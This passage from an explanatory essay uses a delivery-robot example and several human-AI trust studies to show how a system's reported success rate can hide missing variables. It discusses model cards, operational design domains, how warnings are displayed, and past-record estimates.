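Both calculations assume that future trips resemble those in the log. Suppose all six failures happened among 20 trips in January. The January failure rate is then 30%, which gives a 66.5% chance of arrival. The other 180 trips had no such failures, so the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 1.7% on their failure rate. The overall figure of 92% is too low for most of the year and far too high for January. Splitting the log by month would show this, but only if someone thinks to do it. If the robot moves to a campus with steeper ramps, or if vandals start to tip robots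 over, the old log can't show how often the robot will fail under the new conditions, however it is split.

After engineers add ice to the planner, it is safer to keep the earlier ice failures in the count, because they are evidence of how often the planner lacks a variable it needs. If ice caused all six failures and the engineers delete them, the count drops to zero and the adjusted figure returns to 95%. A team that deletes failures as soon as it fixes their cause will always have a nearly perfect record, however often new causes appear. Counting every failure that was outside the model on the day it happened avoids this, though it will overstate the rate if omissions are becoming rarer.

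### Documents that define intended use

Developers already write down much of the information that belongs in a scope statement. A *model card*, which researchers led by Margaret Mitchell proposed in 2019, is a short document published with a machine-learning model. It describes the model's intended and unsuitable uses, and how well the model performed in tests on different groups and under different conditions.

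For automated vehicles, the corresponding document describes the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as road type, speed, weather and time of day. When the vehicle reaches the edge of this domain, the system must either ask a person to take over or bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself, depending on its level of automation. A campus robot's domain might be "paved paths, no ice, below 6 km/h", with a rule that the robot stops and calls the dispatcher if it leaves that domain.

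A model card has no such rule. Its author writes it once for the whole model, while the dispatcher needs to know about this morning's trip. A card's warning that the model was "not tested on ice" doesn't help a dispatcher who sees only "95%". An operating domain is more useful during a trip, but only for conditions that a person or sensor can check, so a robot whose domain excludes ice still needs a way to detect it.

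A working group convened by the UK's medical-device regulator has recommended that users know what was missing from the data behind a model. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports the group's discussions of models that predict heart attacks. One neural network classified two patients as high risk, each with 97% confidence, but was right about only one. Of all the patients it flagged in the test data, 43% were at high risk.

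The group concluded that clinicians need to understand what a model's confidence is based on, including gaps and biases in the training data. A patient may have symptoms or other illnesses that those data did not include, so clinicians should know which data the developers used when they decide whether to accept a recommendation. The group also wanted the documentation to name the kinds of patients and situations for which a model performs poorly.

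This is sensible advice, but the accompanying pilot study didn't test it. Eight clinicians diagnosed ten synthetic patients, then saw the network's diagnosis, its confidence and an explanation. In five of the six cases where they disagreed with the network, they changed their diagnosis to match it. This improved their accuracy overall, though it led them to a wrong answer for a high-risk patient. The clinicians had the same patient data as the models, so they had no additional symptom to notice. To test the recommendation, researchers would have to give clinicians a relevant fact that the model lacks and tell only some of them that the model lacks it.

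### What happens when people learn about a limitation

*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* describes an experiment close to such a test, but with house prices instead of patients. The 664 participants practiced on 12 houses, then predicted the prices of another 12. They could see a model's prediction and some features of each house that the model could not use. Some learned during practice that the model lacked information, and some of these also saw reminders of which features it lacked during each prediction.

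Accuracy did not improve overall, and the general message during practice made predictions worse among people with little experience of house prices. The specific reminders offset that harm. The general message may have hurt because novices who learn only that something is missing adjust the figure without knowing by how much. The dispatcher doesn't need to make a fine adjustment, because ice on the ramp is a reason to cancel.

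*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) also found that a general warning had little effect. In the study, 418 British adults rated an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Groups first received different amounts of information about the system, and one group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the assessment a great deal. That group noticed the warning, scoring 3.99 on a five-point check, compared with 3.40 for everyone else. But the warning had only small, inconsistent effects on how well people's trust matched the system's performance, and these appeared mostly in comparison with the group that had the least information.

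Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered far more than what they learned beforehand. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust in each assessment matched performance, and the introductory information added about 3%. But part of this difference comes from the measure itself. The AI was right more often in some sets than in others, so a person who gave every assessment the same rating would match performance better in some sets than in others. In the raw trust ratings, the cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the information added 5.4%. Participants also didn't find out which assessments were correct, so the experiment gives little reason to expect people to learn from experience.

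The warning about images also applied equally to all 15 lesions, so it gave no more reason to distrust one assessment than another, just like a general warning that appears every day. A reminder that names a feature and appears beside a particular decision is more likely to change that decision, though the house-price study shows that even this may do no more than prevent harm.

Describing what a system did consider could make matters worse. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) tested this with a simplified hiring decision in which the researchers withheld one factor, the candidate's personality fit, from the AI. It found that revealing the AI's reasoning increased people's trust but crowded out knowledge that only they had. A dispatcher who reads a long list of modeled variables may similarly assume that the engineers thought of everything.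 The fuller report therefore puts the omissions near the top and the modeled variables lower down.

A language model could go further and ask for what is missing. For the distributor's contract, it might reply: "Yes, if 'Trademarks' has its everyday meaning. The definition is not in the text supplied, so please add it." The checklist procedure for benefit claims showed that software can name missing facts when official guidance lists what to look for. But that test scored the system's decisions, not whether anyone then found the facts. The hiring study leaves it to future experiments to test systems that ask users for information. It adds that researchers may first need to find out whether people realize they know something the AI doesn't.

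### Unread warnings and incomplete lists

People often ignore disclaimers, and getting them to read one may not be enough. In the skin-lesion experiment, participants who had taken in the warning still changed their ratings very little. A display can make the condition harder to skip by putting it in the same sentence as the number, as in "95% if the paths are dry".

The software could also ask for the condition before showing any number. The dispatcher would select "dry", "icy" or "not checked", and the software would show 95% only for "dry" and no estimate for "icy". Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to commit to their own judgment before seeing it. A busy dispatcher might get used to selecting "dry" without looking, so the operator should occasionally compare these entries with the weather.

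Long lists are a different problem, because the item that matters may be the ninth of twenty. The clinicians in the working group wanted a concise briefing, and even charts the data scientists considered simple took them too long to interpret. One way to shorten a list is to estimate what each item is worth. Knowing about ice saves $39 on an icy morning, and one morning in ten is icy, so the ice line is worth up to $3.90 per trip. A fault that always stops the robot but occurs on one trip in 1,000 is worth at most 7 cents, even if the dispatcher could detect it every time. If checking an item takes 50 cents' worth of the dispatcher's time, only the ice line belongs on the main display, and it can be removed in July, when there is no ice.

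It also helps to consider who can check each item. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) includes a table of the information available from a system's logs and from a human in its test environment. The logs capture exact times and completed actions. The human knows the content of conversations and the user's intentions, but may misremember what happened. Combining the two sources helped, but the researchers had designed the environment so that neither was sufficient alone, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

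A similar table for the robot would list battery charge as something the software can detect, and ice on the ramp and a ten o'clock fire drill as things only the dispatcher can observe. The dispatcher's items belong on the main display, since the software can check its own. A hidden crack in an axle might be undetectable to both, and a warning about it would only take up space.

The past-record line allows for causes that nobody has listed, much as "all other problems" does on a fault tree, but its figure comes from counted failures instead of a reader's guess. It can't be used to predict what the next unlisted cause will be, and it is reliable only to the extent that future trips resemble past ones. But including it keeps the report from implying that the chance of an unlisted failure is zero.

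A new robot has no record, so the report should give only the conditional estimate, marked "no record yet". The operator can build a record by sending cheap parcels with a person walking nearby. After 30 trips without a failure from unlisted causes, the upper bound on the rate of such failures is about 10%. That is still too high for these prices, since a 95% estimate could mean a real chance as low as 85.5%, but it is the first figure for unlisted causes that doesn't depend on someone thinking of them in advance.
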